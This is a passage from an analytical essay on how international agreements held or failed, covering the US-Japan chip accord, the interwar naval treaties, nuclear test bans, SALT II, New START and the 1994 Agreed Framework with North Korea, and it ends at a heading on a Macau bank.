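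The panel answered yes to both. Firms had produced and sold freely between September 1986 and January 1987, when MITI applied little pressure. Japan had also undercut its own defence by claiming credit for production cuts and stricter export licensing in an April 1987 paper meant to satisfy Washington. The panel concluded that Japan was exerting "maximum possible pressure" on firms, and that both the scheme and licensing delays of up to three months broke GATT's rule against export restrictions. It found no proof, however, that Japan's efforts to increase chip imports favoured American companies.

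SUNS (1988) reported that Japan's representative disputed parts of the reasoning but promised to change the scheme to comply. Japan announced that it would stop monitoring prices in other countries. The two governments lost that part of the agreement soon after it began to work, because it came at the expense of countries that had not signed it.

The 20% target had a longer and stranger history. Irwin's figures for the foreign share of the Japanese market give a different verdict at almost every date:

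| Period | Foreign share |
|---|---|
| April–June 1986, before the agreement | 8.5% |
| January–March 1987, before the tariffs | 9.0% |
| July–September 1989 | 13.6% |
| January–March 1991 | 13.4% |
| October–December 1992 | 20.2% |
| Mid-1993 | Nearly 18% |

In early 1991, near the end of the agreement's five-year term, the target looked like a failure. The governments then renewed the agreement, moved the 20% figure into the public text and gave themselves until the end of 1992 to reach it. They also stated in the text that the figure was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor. Foreign firms reached it in the final quarter of that year, contrary to almost every prediction.

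A weak Japanese economy helped them reach the target. Irwin attributes the longer rise mainly to MITI's pressure on buyers and to American firms' greater presence in Japan. He finds little evidence in the sales data that demand had simply shifted towards products Americans made better. The foreign share might still have risen without the agreement, though probably not as far.

The American side had changed in the meantime. The price of one common type of DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, partly because of MITI's production cuts. US computer makers, who had to pay the higher price, formed a lobby in 1989 to oppose the price controls, and the two governments dropped those controls in the 1991 renewal. Japanese chip makers had less to complain about, because the higher prices earned them an estimated $1.2 billion on a single type of chip in 1988, and they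 may have later complied partly out of self-interest.

There is little sign that Prime Minister Nakasone turned against the agreement. The more serious rival explanation is that MITI itself resisted the rules on other markets, since it denied ever having promised to stop dumping in other countries. Irwin attributes the failure of those rules to MITI's lack of power over the firms. In a comment published with Irwin's chapter, the economist Andrew Dick accepts Irwin's chronology but blames MITI's "intransigence", along with European objections.

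The order of events does not settle whether MITI was unable or unwilling to enforce the agreement. It tightened licensing in January 1987 and recommended a 10% cut in output in February, before the tariffs, which suggests that it was trying. But by the end of January the Americans had given Japan 60 days to show that it was enforcing the agreement, so MITI may have been responding to the threat. MITI also liked production cuts because they brought it closer to the industry cartel it wanted. Irwin's explanation fits better with the firms' behaviour in the first months, but economists could still disagree about the same facts.

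### Threats that reached the people resisting

The obstruction came from a different place each time, and so did whatever broke it.

| | Björkö, 1905 | Textiles, 1969 | Chips, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the promise | The Tsar | Prime Minister Sato | The Japanese government, through MITI |
| Who stood in the way | The foreign minister and Witte | MITI and the textile industry | Chip makers, and perhaps MITI |
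| How | They made French approval a condition | They withheld cooperation | They kept selling at low prices |
| Pressure from the other side | Reproachful letters | Threat of import quotas | Tariffs on the chip makers' other goods |
| Result | Lapsed within months | New agreement after 23 months | Dumping ended by late 1987; 20% share reached in late 1992 |

The Kaiser appealed to the Tsar's honour, but Lamsdorf and Witte were the main obstacles, and Germany had no leverage over them. The American threats worked better because the losses would fall on the people who were resisting. Textile quotas would have hurt the firms that opposed export limits, and the 1987 tariffs hit the companies that were ignoring MITI. Retaliation can therefore help with involuntary defection if the retaliating government knows who is blocking the deal and can put pressure on them.

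Using trade threats to overcome a ministry's resistance would be harder elsewhere. Japan depended on the United States for its defence and for much of its export trade, so American threats carried unusual weight. Trade sanctions would also put little pressure on a military service or a security agency, which has no exports to lose. Japan's navy was a far stronger opponent of the interwar naval treaties than MITI was of the textile deal. In chip sales today, the officials who can stall an agreement often work in the exporting government's own licensing office.

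Earlier consultation would have helped in 1905 and 1969, if only by showing the leaders that they had no deal to sign. In 1986 the responsible ministry, MITI, took part in the negotiations from the start, but it had the same difficulty with the companies it was supposed to direct. Japan's electronics industry felt that MITI had abandoned it in the final bargain, which may be why some firms were slow to comply.

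Enforcement by threat also left people on both sides warier about future agreements, an effect that a count of kept and broken agreements would not show. After the textile dispute, Nixon was determined never again to make a concession before receiving what he was promised in return. In December 1993, as Americans complained about the slipping market share, a MITI official said that his ministry would "never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement".

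## Arms limits that took effect and how they ended

Japanese governments accepted limits on their warships in 1922 and again in 1930 over the objections of the Naval General Staff, and the limits lasted until the end of 1936. American presidents later won approval for several nuclear limits, often by promising sceptics more money for weapons the limits did not cover. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the main limits of the SALT II treaty for years without ratifying it.

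### Counting battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly pay for. Japan's navy took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that good arguments for restraint achieved nothing until Britain could no longer afford the race and the Americans had little need for more ships. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, similarly thought that Japan could not fight the United States without borrowing, and that only the United States could lend it enough.

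At the Washington conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state offered to scrap 30 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction. Five powers signed a treaty the following February, and the US Senate approved it by 74 votes to one.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Capital ships as a share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
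| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | 33% |

No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the five powers agreed to start building almost none for ten years.

Japan's naval experts had insisted on 70% of the American total, which they considered the minimum for defending the western Pacific. American codebreakers reading Tokyo's telegrams learned that the government would settle for 60%, so the American negotiators held out for that. Katō overruled his chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji (no relation), and accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in places such as the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, a larger American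 fleet was less of a threat to Japan.

The treaty worked without inspectors because battleships were hard to hide. They took years to build, in a few large shipyards, and legislatures usually voted the money in public. The treaty named the ships each country could keep and defined a common unit, standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. Governments had to report the dates, dimensions and displacement of each replacement ship. Finke sees the treaty as a precedent for a cap on AI training and values it for setting numerical limits on ships that did not yet exist.

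Foreign observers could count ships but had no way to weigh them, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Cheating on this scale improved individual ships but did not much change the balance between fleets.

### Building what the treaty left out

The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. Navies soon treated the maximum, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, as the standard design and began competing in cruisers instead of battleships. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop this, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on which cruisers to limit.

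Designers also looked for gaps in the definitions. Carriers below 10,000 tons did not count towards the totals, so Japan designed a smaller one, the *Ryūjō*. Negotiators closed that gap in 1930, before the ship was finished, but the new treaty exempted surface ships below 600 tons. Japan then built very small, heavily armed torpedo boats, and one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934. The Japanese navy also developed long-range land-based bombers, which neither treaty limited.

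Even with the substitutes, the treaty saved money. Japan's naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and the mid-1920s, and the great powers built far fewer battleships than they had planned. The treaty also made carriers more attractive by letting the United States and Japan convert unfinished capital ships instead of scrapping them. Though nobody in 1922 had intended it, those carriers proved more useful in the Pacific war than the battleships they replaced.

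### Hamaguchi's victory and its cost

The London conference of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan again asked for 70% of American strength, including in heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns. The compromise limited Japan to 60% in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed to delay its last three, so Japan would keep about 72% until near the treaty's end. Across all the newly limited types, Japan received just under 70%. It got equality in submarines, but at about 53,000 tons instead of the 78,000 it wanted.

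Katō Kanji, the adviser overruled at Washington, was now chief of the Naval General Staff and rejected the terms. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi had just won a large majority in a general election and was running the navy ministry while its minister was in London. On 1 April his cabinet accepted the compromise. Court officials delayed Katō's audience with the emperor until the next day, when it was too late to stop the telegram to London.

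The naval staff then shifted its argument from tonnage to the constitution. The emperor commanded the armed forces, and Katō's supporters claimed that the cabinet could not fix the size of the fleet without the staff's consent. If Hamaguchi had accepted this, the navy would have gained a permanent veto over arms treaties. The opposition party made the same charge in parliament. Katō resigned in June, but the treaty still had to pass the Privy Council, an appointed body that advised the emperor on treaties. Its members were hostile, but Hamaguchi refused to compromise, and they approved the treaty on 1 October.

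Six weeks later a young nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station. He died of his wounds in August 1931. The government had also promised the navy compensation, and a programme approved in 1931 provided for 39 new ships and more naval aircraft. Four were *Mogami*-class cruisers, which carried 6.1-inch guns to meet the treaty's definition of a light cruiser. The navy designed them to take 8-inch guns later, and fitted those guns after the treaty expired.

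Hamaguchi had overcome opposition to the London treaty, but its opponents remained in the government. The army seized Manchuria in 1931, naval officers assassinated another prime minister in 1932, and the navy then forced many of the treaty's supporters into retirement. By 1934, officers who had opposed the limits controlled naval policy. That December, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It left a new round of talks in January 1936, and the Washington and London limits expired at the end of that year.

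Leeds found that states break alliances more often after their institutions change. Japan's case would fit this pattern, except that Japan left the treaty lawfully rather than breaking it. Its signature in 1922 had depended on a navy minister with the authority to overrule his experts, and by 1934 no minister would have tried to do so.

Abandoning the naval limits probably made Japan less safe. They had restrained the United States, which could build far more ships than Japan. Congress had not paid for a fleet of the permitted size, but in 1940 it authorised an expansion of the navy by about 70%. The remaining naval powers had meanwhile signed a weaker treaty with an escape clause. They used the clause in 1938 to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, after Japan refused to say what it was building. Japan was building the *Yamato*, at well over 60,000 tons.

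### Safeguards for the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963. They left out underground tests because instruments could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Like the Washington treaty, it covered what each side could observe from outside.

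The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, worried that the ban would slow American weapons research while the Soviet Union cheated or prepared secretly to resume testing. They supported the treaty on condition that the government accept four safeguards:

- It would carry out an extensive and continuing programme of underground tests.
- It would keep its nuclear weapons laboratories modern and well staffed.
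- It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly.
- It would improve its ability to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

President Kennedy confirmed these commitments in a letter to Senate leaders. The air force chief, Curtis LeMay, told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it. But endorsements from the chiefs and from Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, gave doubtful senators a reason to vote yes. The Senate approved the treaty in September, 80 to 19.

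The first safeguard preserved most of the activity that many supporters of a ban wanted to stop. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, about two-thirds of them after the treaty. Yet the three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout declined sharply. The treaty has no end date and is still in force. The safeguards did not interfere with reducing fallout, but from the start they greatly limited how much the treaty could slow the development of new weapons.

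### Why doves pay more

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that such bargains cost some presidents more than others. In their model, politicians balance spending at home against influence abroad. If a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share n, a politician's payoff is:

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + n)

The first part is what remains for other purposes. The second is the country's share of some international prize, multiplied by g, the value the politician puts on that prize. A hawk has a high g and a dove a low one.

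Suppose both countries spend 25% of their resources on their militaries, and a treaty would cut this to 16%. With three invented values of g, the payoffs are:

| Outcome | Dovish president (g = 0.64) | Deciding senator (g = 1) | Hawkish expert (g = 1.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| Both countries cut | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.56 |
| The rival cheats | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.40 |

A dovish president, a hawkish president and the senator with the deciding vote would all gain if both countries cut their arms. But the dovish president would also gain a little if the rival cheated, because she wanted to spend less anyway. The senator therefore can't tell from her support whether the rival will comply. A hawkish president would lose if the rival cheated, so his signature would reassure the senator.

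A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over an expert in the Senate who has the same information as she does. Suppose the expert belongs to the other party and values denying her a success at 0.15, so that having no treaty is worth 1.62 to him. He will endorse a safe treaty for a payment worth 0.06, but he would want 0.22 to endorse an unsafe one. If she gives up as much as he receives, she would make the first payment, because a safe treaty gains her 0.09, but not the second, because an unsafe treaty gains her only 0.02. Other senators who see the expert accept a small payment can therefore conclude that the treaty is safe, even though they know the president bought his support.

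Leaders usually win endorsements for an arms treaty by offering military spending in areas the treaty doesn't limit, because trading a bridge or a tax break for an endorsement on national security would look corrupt.

Kreps and her colleagues tested the argument by comparing SALT I with SALT II, and the 2002 Moscow Treaty with New START. In each pair, a Republican president signed the first treaty and a Democratic president signed the second. The table also includes two test bans.

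| Agreement | President who signed | Senate vote | Main concessions at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 | The four safeguards |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 | Weapons he already wanted |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | None | A larger defence budget |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 | New safeguards and money for the laboratories |
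| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Bush, Republican | Unanimous | Almost none |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation |

Nixon also needed the Joint Chiefs' support, and they asked for the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. But he had requested money for Trident before he concluded SALT I, and Henry Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" both anyway. Senator Jackson accepted a promise that the next agreement would set equal limits for the United States and the Soviet Union.

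The pattern fits the theory, but a simpler explanation fits it almost as well. Democratic senators generally like arms control, so a Republican president can add their votes to those of loyal Republicans. A Democratic president has to win votes from senators who dislike both the treaty and the president. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that hawkishness and partisan bias have the same effect in their model and are hard to distinguish in practice. Their best evidence that trust also mattered comes from New START, where Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively over them.

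The concessions a president must make to win Senate support for a treaty can vary. Clinton offered safeguards with the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but only 7% of the Republicans who voted supported it, and no influential hawk in the Senate vouched for it.

### SALT II without ratification

Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II in June 1979. It capped each side's long-range missiles and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits on missiles with several warheads. Carter had already cancelled the B-1 bomber, so hawks in both parties doubted his judgement on defence. After the 1978 elections, a White House adviser, Madeleine Albright, estimated that to get the treaty approved he needed to keep the votes he had and win 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

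Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and the Republican leader in the Senate opposed it, though one conservative opponent said during the summer, "I smell ratification." The White House turned to Sam Nunn, a Democrat known for his expertise in military affairs. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3%. Carter disliked the demand, and three senators on the other side of the debate warned him that it violated the spirit of the treaty. On 12 December, Carter announced an increase of about 4%.

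By then, the concessions needed to win Senate approval of SALT II were growing faster than Carter was willing to make them. In August, officials had revealed a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which turned out to have been there for years. In November, Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty, by nine votes to six. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Dan Caldwell, a historian of the debate whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in the middle or end of August.

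Nobody can test that claim, but the sequence shows how delay and changed circumstances worked together. The invasion changed what senators believed about Soviet intentions, though it did not alter the number of Soviet missiles or make them harder to count. The treaty was still unratified when the invasion happened because four months of bargaining over the budget had delayed it.

Ronald Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but as president he said the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not take the country over a treaty limit. The Soviet Union also broadly kept to the main limits, although the United States accused it of testing a forbidden new missile and encrypting test data.

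Both governments had practical reasons for this. The Soviet Union could have quickly put more warheads on its largest missiles, and the American military preferred a rival whose forces it could predict. Informal observance also required less than the treaty would have. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 missiles and bombers in 1979 and would have had to remove some 250 of them under a treaty in force. The informal arrangement preserved a ceiling without those cuts, and the Soviet total stayed near its 1979 level.

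The United States could leave SALT II easily because it had never ratified the treaty. Reagan announced in May 1986 that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, citing Soviet violations. In November, the air force exceeded the treaty's limit by putting cruise missiles on one more B-52 bomber. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985.

The United States and the Soviet Union also said they would respect the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear explosions in two treaties signed before SALT II, although the Senate had not yet approved them. Nixon signed the first in 1974 and Ford signed the second in 1976. The Senate approved both in 1990, by 98 votes to none.

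### The price of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In some ways it required less than the Moscow Treaty it replaced. For example, it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The Obama administration therefore expected an easy vote.

New START needed the votes of at least nine Republican senators. The party's senators largely left negotiating with the administration to Jon Kyl, a long-standing opponent of arms control, and administration officials contacted him at least 30 times between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama sent the treaty to the Senate in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear weapons complex. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, for a total of about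 $85 billion. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not limit American missile defences.

Kyl still opposed the treaty. Obama left the offer in place and used it to win over another hawkish Republican, Bob Corker, while former Republican secretaries of state endorsed the treaty. The Senate approved it on 22 December. Kyl's refusal fits the model poorly, since in the model an expert endorses a safe treaty if he receives enough in return. Kyl may have wanted more than Obama could give, or been bargaining for money he expected to get either way.

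New START entered into force in February 2011 for ten years, and it allowed the United States and Russia to extend it once for up to five more. In 2020 the Trump administration offered a shorter extension if Russia accepted a freeze on all warheads and new verification measures, and Russia refused. President Biden agreed to the full five years two weeks after taking office. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* dates the extension agreement to 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. Biden could act that quickly because the Senate had approved the extension clause as part of the treaty in 2010.

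### Suspension and expiry

Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending New START. He said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined the arms talks. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* explains that Russia stopped exchanging data and refused to resume inspections, which both sides had paused during the pandemic, but promised to respect the numerical limits. The treaty had a withdrawal clause but no provision for suspension. Washington called the move a violation and withheld its own data in response.

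American intelligence could still watch Russian forces by satellite and other means. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. In its report on 2024, the department said Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The department could notice a new missile silo much more easily than an extra warhead inside an existing missile, which inspections had been meant to detect.

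In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said this sounded "like a good idea". In January, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, he told The New York Times that "if it expires, it expires". The United States had not formally replied to the offer when the treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

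Trump never asked for an extension of New START, so no ministry or legislature blocked one. The United States objected mainly that circumstances had changed. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, wanted a new agreement to deal with China's growing arsenal and to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out. Both concerns were reasonable, but neither explains why the United States could not have kept the old limits while it negotiated. China refused to join the talks, arguing that the two larger nuclear powers should cut first.

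Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 11 February that his country would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later an American official, Christopher Yeaw, denied that there was any such agreement, according to RFE/RL. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source saying the two countries were not in dialogue. In October the Kremlin's spokesman called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous", as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported.

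Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), officials had played down hopes of a major deal, and none emerged. The White House said that the three leaders had reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. That gap makes a common ceiling hard to design, because a limit near China's level would require enormous cuts by the other two, while a limit near theirs would allow China a huge expansion.

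Mutual restraint is less stable now than it was under SALT II. Reagan publicly tied American restraint to Soviet restraint, whereas the current US administration denies having any understanding. Congress has also begun paying for ways to exceed the old limits. It provided $62 million towards reopening submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START. It also ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on land-based missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*.

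The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if both fully loaded every missile and bomber, though it considers this highly unlikely. Bombers could take on weapons within days or weeks, but submarines would need many months because each must return to port.

### What the lasting limits shared

In all of these agreements, the governments owned what they had agreed to limit. A president who ordered a submarine dismantled could expect the navy to do it, whereas MITI had to persuade private Japanese chip makers to change their prices or customers. Government ownership made it much easier for each party to hold the others to the agreement, and satellites or foreign observers could check most of the results.

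The limits also stayed fairly close to what each government could accept without relying on the other side's goodwill. Britain was running out of money for battleships in 1922, and the signatories of the 1963 treaty could move their tests underground. This helps explain why the agreements lasted and why some achieved less than their supporters hoped. Governments chose to limit things they could count and were willing to give up, so these agreements provide little evidence of how a limit on something hidden or indispensable would fare.

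Ratification had a limited effect on whether states kept to arms limits. Japan left the naval treaties and Russia halted New START inspections despite having ratified the agreements, while the United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II without ratifying it. Ratification did have practical uses. It gave New START's inspection system the legal basis it needed, whereas the Soviet Union never made the reductions that SALT II would have required. Because the Senate had already approved New START's extension clause, the treaty could be extended in 2021, when there was no time for another vote before it expired.

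Domestic opponents usually outlasted the agreement. Hamaguchi overcame the naval staff on one treaty, but the staff's supporters took over naval policy within four years. American opponents of New START lost in 2010 but were still attacking it in 2023, when members of the House Armed Services Committee called its extension "naive". A fixed term gave such opponents a date to work towards. Treaties with no end date can also fail, and the United States left one, the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in 2002.

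### Whether the payments weakened the limits

Kreps and colleagues point out that concessions to hawks make the overall reduction in military effort smaller than one would expect from a treaty's headline figures. The clearest case is the test ban, after which underground testing continued on a large scale. But the concessions mostly left the treaty limits intact. The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered hawks, perhaps because they planned to modernise too.

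The modernisation that New START's opponents received mostly replaces ageing weapons rather than adding to the arsenal. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a plan to replace 14 missile submarines, which had 20 usable tubes each under the treaty, with 12 that have 16 each, reducing the total from 280 tubes to 192. Much of the modernisation would probably have happened without the treaty, since Obama accepted that some was necessary. Today, the United States could add warheads quickly mainly by loading them onto existing missiles that carry fewer than they can hold.

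Japan's 1931 programme gave money and ships, including cruisers built for conversion once the treaty expired, to the organisation most determined to end the limits. The American payments also strengthened institutions with an interest in new weapons, but they did no comparable damage to the treaties they helped secure.

In Kreps and colleagues' model, the treaty and the payment either both take effect or both fail. In practice, the payments outlasted the treaties. Carter's defence increase continued after SALT II collapsed, and the United States is still building its new submarines after New START has expired. Obama could have asked Congress to make some of the money conditional on New START staying in force, but senators who wanted the weapons and disliked the limits would have had little reason to agree.

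## The nuclear agreements with North Korea and Iran

Naval treaties and missile limits covered weapons that governments owned and could order dismantled. In its nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran, the United States offered fuel oil, power stations and sanctions relief in exchange for promises about nuclear work, some of which is far easier to hide than a battleship. Presidents needed Congress, allies, foreign companies and the Treasury to deliver what the United States had offered.

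### The bargain of 1994

In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon. Ashton Carter, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later told the American television programme Frontline that the rods contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. North Korea was also building two larger reactors. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, estimated that the small reactor could make about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year. The larger two would add 200 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs.

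Under the *Agreed Framework* (1994), signed on 21 October, North Korea would freeze all three reactors and the plant that extracted plutonium from their fuel. The United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less useful for making bombs, and would supply heavy fuel oil until the first was ready. A new consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), took on both jobs. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' cost.

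| Promise | Deadline in the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its plutonium plants under inspection | One month | Inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002 |
| Both sides reduce barriers to trade and finance | Three months | Washington eased a few restrictions in 1995 and many more in 2000 |
| The United States seeks a contract for the reactors | Six months | KEDO and North Korea finished negotiating it in December 1995, almost eight months late |
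| The United States arranges 500,000 tons of oil a year | An agreed schedule | Most of it came, often late, until December 2002 |
| The consortium supplies two reactors | Target date of 2003 | KEDO abandoned them in 2006, about a third complete |
| North Korea accounts for all its past nuclear material | Before key nuclear parts arrive | It never reached this stage |
| North Korea dismantles the frozen plants | When the new reactors are complete | It never reached this stage |

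Because of this order, a delay in building the reactors also delayed the inspections that sceptics in Washington most wanted. Without those inspections, members of Congress had less reason to keep paying.

The State Department avoided a binding agreement because, its officials told GAO, they wanted to be free to respond to North Korea's conduct. They pointed out that the preamble said the two countries had "decided" rather than "agreed" to act. But KEDO then signed a binding contract to supply the reactors, and Congress formally approved neither document. GAO warned that such arrangements can pressure Congress to fund a deal it had little part in making. Congress's own advisers disagreed about how to classify the deal, since the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* called it an executive agreement.

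### Oil promised in tons and paid for in dollars

Eighteen days after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses of Congress. Most of them disliked the deal. Stephen Bosworth, KEDO's first director, later said it had become "a political orphan within two weeks", according to ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats.

Congress had no vote on the Agreed Framework, but it controlled the American share of the oil money, about $30 million a year, and never cut it off while the freeze lasted. In 1998, after threatening to refuse, it granted the full $35 million that President Clinton had requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*. In return, Clinton had to appoint a North Korea policy coordinator and send Congress more reports. *Congress' Role in U.S. Assistance to North Korea* reports that from 1998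 the president also had to certify progress in nuclear and missile talks before releasing the money.

The larger problem was that about $30 million was too little to buy 500,000 tons of oil. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) puts the cost of the 1996 deliveries at $67 million. KEDO asked other countries for the rest and borrowed when they didn't give enough, and by May 1997 it owed about $46 million. The United States had promised a quantity of oil, but legislatures approved sums of money, so whether the money was enough depended on the price of oil. A ton cost over $136, including freight, in October 1996 and less than $86 in February 1999. $35 million would buy about 257,000 tons at the 1996 price and about 407,000 at the 1999 price.

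KEDO completed its 1996 oil deliveries on time, but finished the 1997 deliveries three months late and the 1998 deliveries four months late. In some months it delivered no oil. In October 1996 it sent 103,500 tons, more than a fifth of the annual amount, to ports that could not handle large quantities quickly. North Korea demanded fixed delivery dates. In February 1999 KEDO gave it a provisional schedule for the first time, but warned that several legislatures still had to approve the funding.

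North Korea caused some of the delays in oil deliveries, for example by changing ports at the last minute. Still, it had received 1.9 million tons by July 1999, close to what it was due. State Department officials acknowledged some evidence that it had used perhaps 5% of the oil for purposes the deal did not allow.

The reactors were much further behind. Work at the site began only in August 1997, after a North Korean submarine ran aground in South Korea and damaged relations between the two countries. A year later North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, which then held up its share of the reactor money for several weeks. KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, too late to finish the reactors by 2003.

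The mood in Congress had meanwhile worsened. In November 1999 an advisory group of nine prominent House Republicans appointed by the Speaker concluded that the North Korean threat had grown considerably in the previous five years. Hathaway and Tama call the group's report the most comprehensive that Congress had released on North Korea policy.

### How the freeze ended

President George W. Bush's administration, which took office in 2001, did not support the reactor project and said so openly, according to a Brookings paper (2006). In October 2002 American diplomats told North Korean officials that they knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which would give the country a way to make bombs without plutonium. The Americans said the North Koreans admitted to the programme, but North Korea later denied having done so.

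At Washington's urging, KEDO stopped oil deliveries starting in December. North Korea blamed the cutoff when it then announced that it would restart the Yongbyon reactor and its plutonium plant, and it expelled the inspectors. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that Bush's officials admitted the intensity of the response had surprised them. They had reason to expect it, because in 1998 the defence secretary, William Cohen, had warned that if the United States failed to pay, North Korea could be producing plutonium again "in a matter of a few weeks", according to the Carnegie Endowment (1998).

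KEDO suspended the reactor project in 2003 and ended it on 31 May 2006, when it was 34.5% complete, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. KEDO blamed North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to do what the supply contract required.

The evidence of North Korean bad faith is strong. Pakistan's president wrote in 2006 that a Pakistani smuggling network had sent North Korea centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The freeze in the Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but North Korea had also promised to "take steps to implement" a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment plants. Although this prohibition was indirect, no American president could have ignored a second, secret route to a bomb.

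Defenders of the deal answer that the United States was the first to fall behind on its commitments. An article on History News Network argues that North Korea threatened to break the accord in 1997 because of American delays, and began seeking enrichment technology soon afterwards. Charles Kartman, a State Department official at the time, says in the article that the deal depended on better relations between the two countries. The sequence fits this explanation, but it would look much the same if North Korea had always meant to keep a second route to nuclear weapons. The default on oil was also not serious enough to explain a secret weapons programme. North Korea had better grounds for complaint in the missing reactors and the slow easing of sanctions.

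The change of president explains the American response to the enrichment better than it explains the enrichment itself. In 1998 Clinton's officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret underground nuclear site. They continued the oil shipments while they negotiated a visit, and the inspectors found an empty tunnel. Bush's officials had stronger evidence of cheating and stopped the oil, but this gave North Korea a reason to restart its plutonium plants, which were much closer to producing a bomb than the enrichment programme was.

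The freeze lasted eight years. In that time, the small reactor alone could have produced about 56 kilograms of plutonium at GAO's rate, enough for 14 bombs if each needs 4 kilograms. That is the maximum for that reactor, since reactors need time for refuelling and repairs, and it leaves out the two larger reactors, which never operated. The fuel rods also stayed in storage until 2003. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, probably with plutonium from those rods.

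### A bank in Macau

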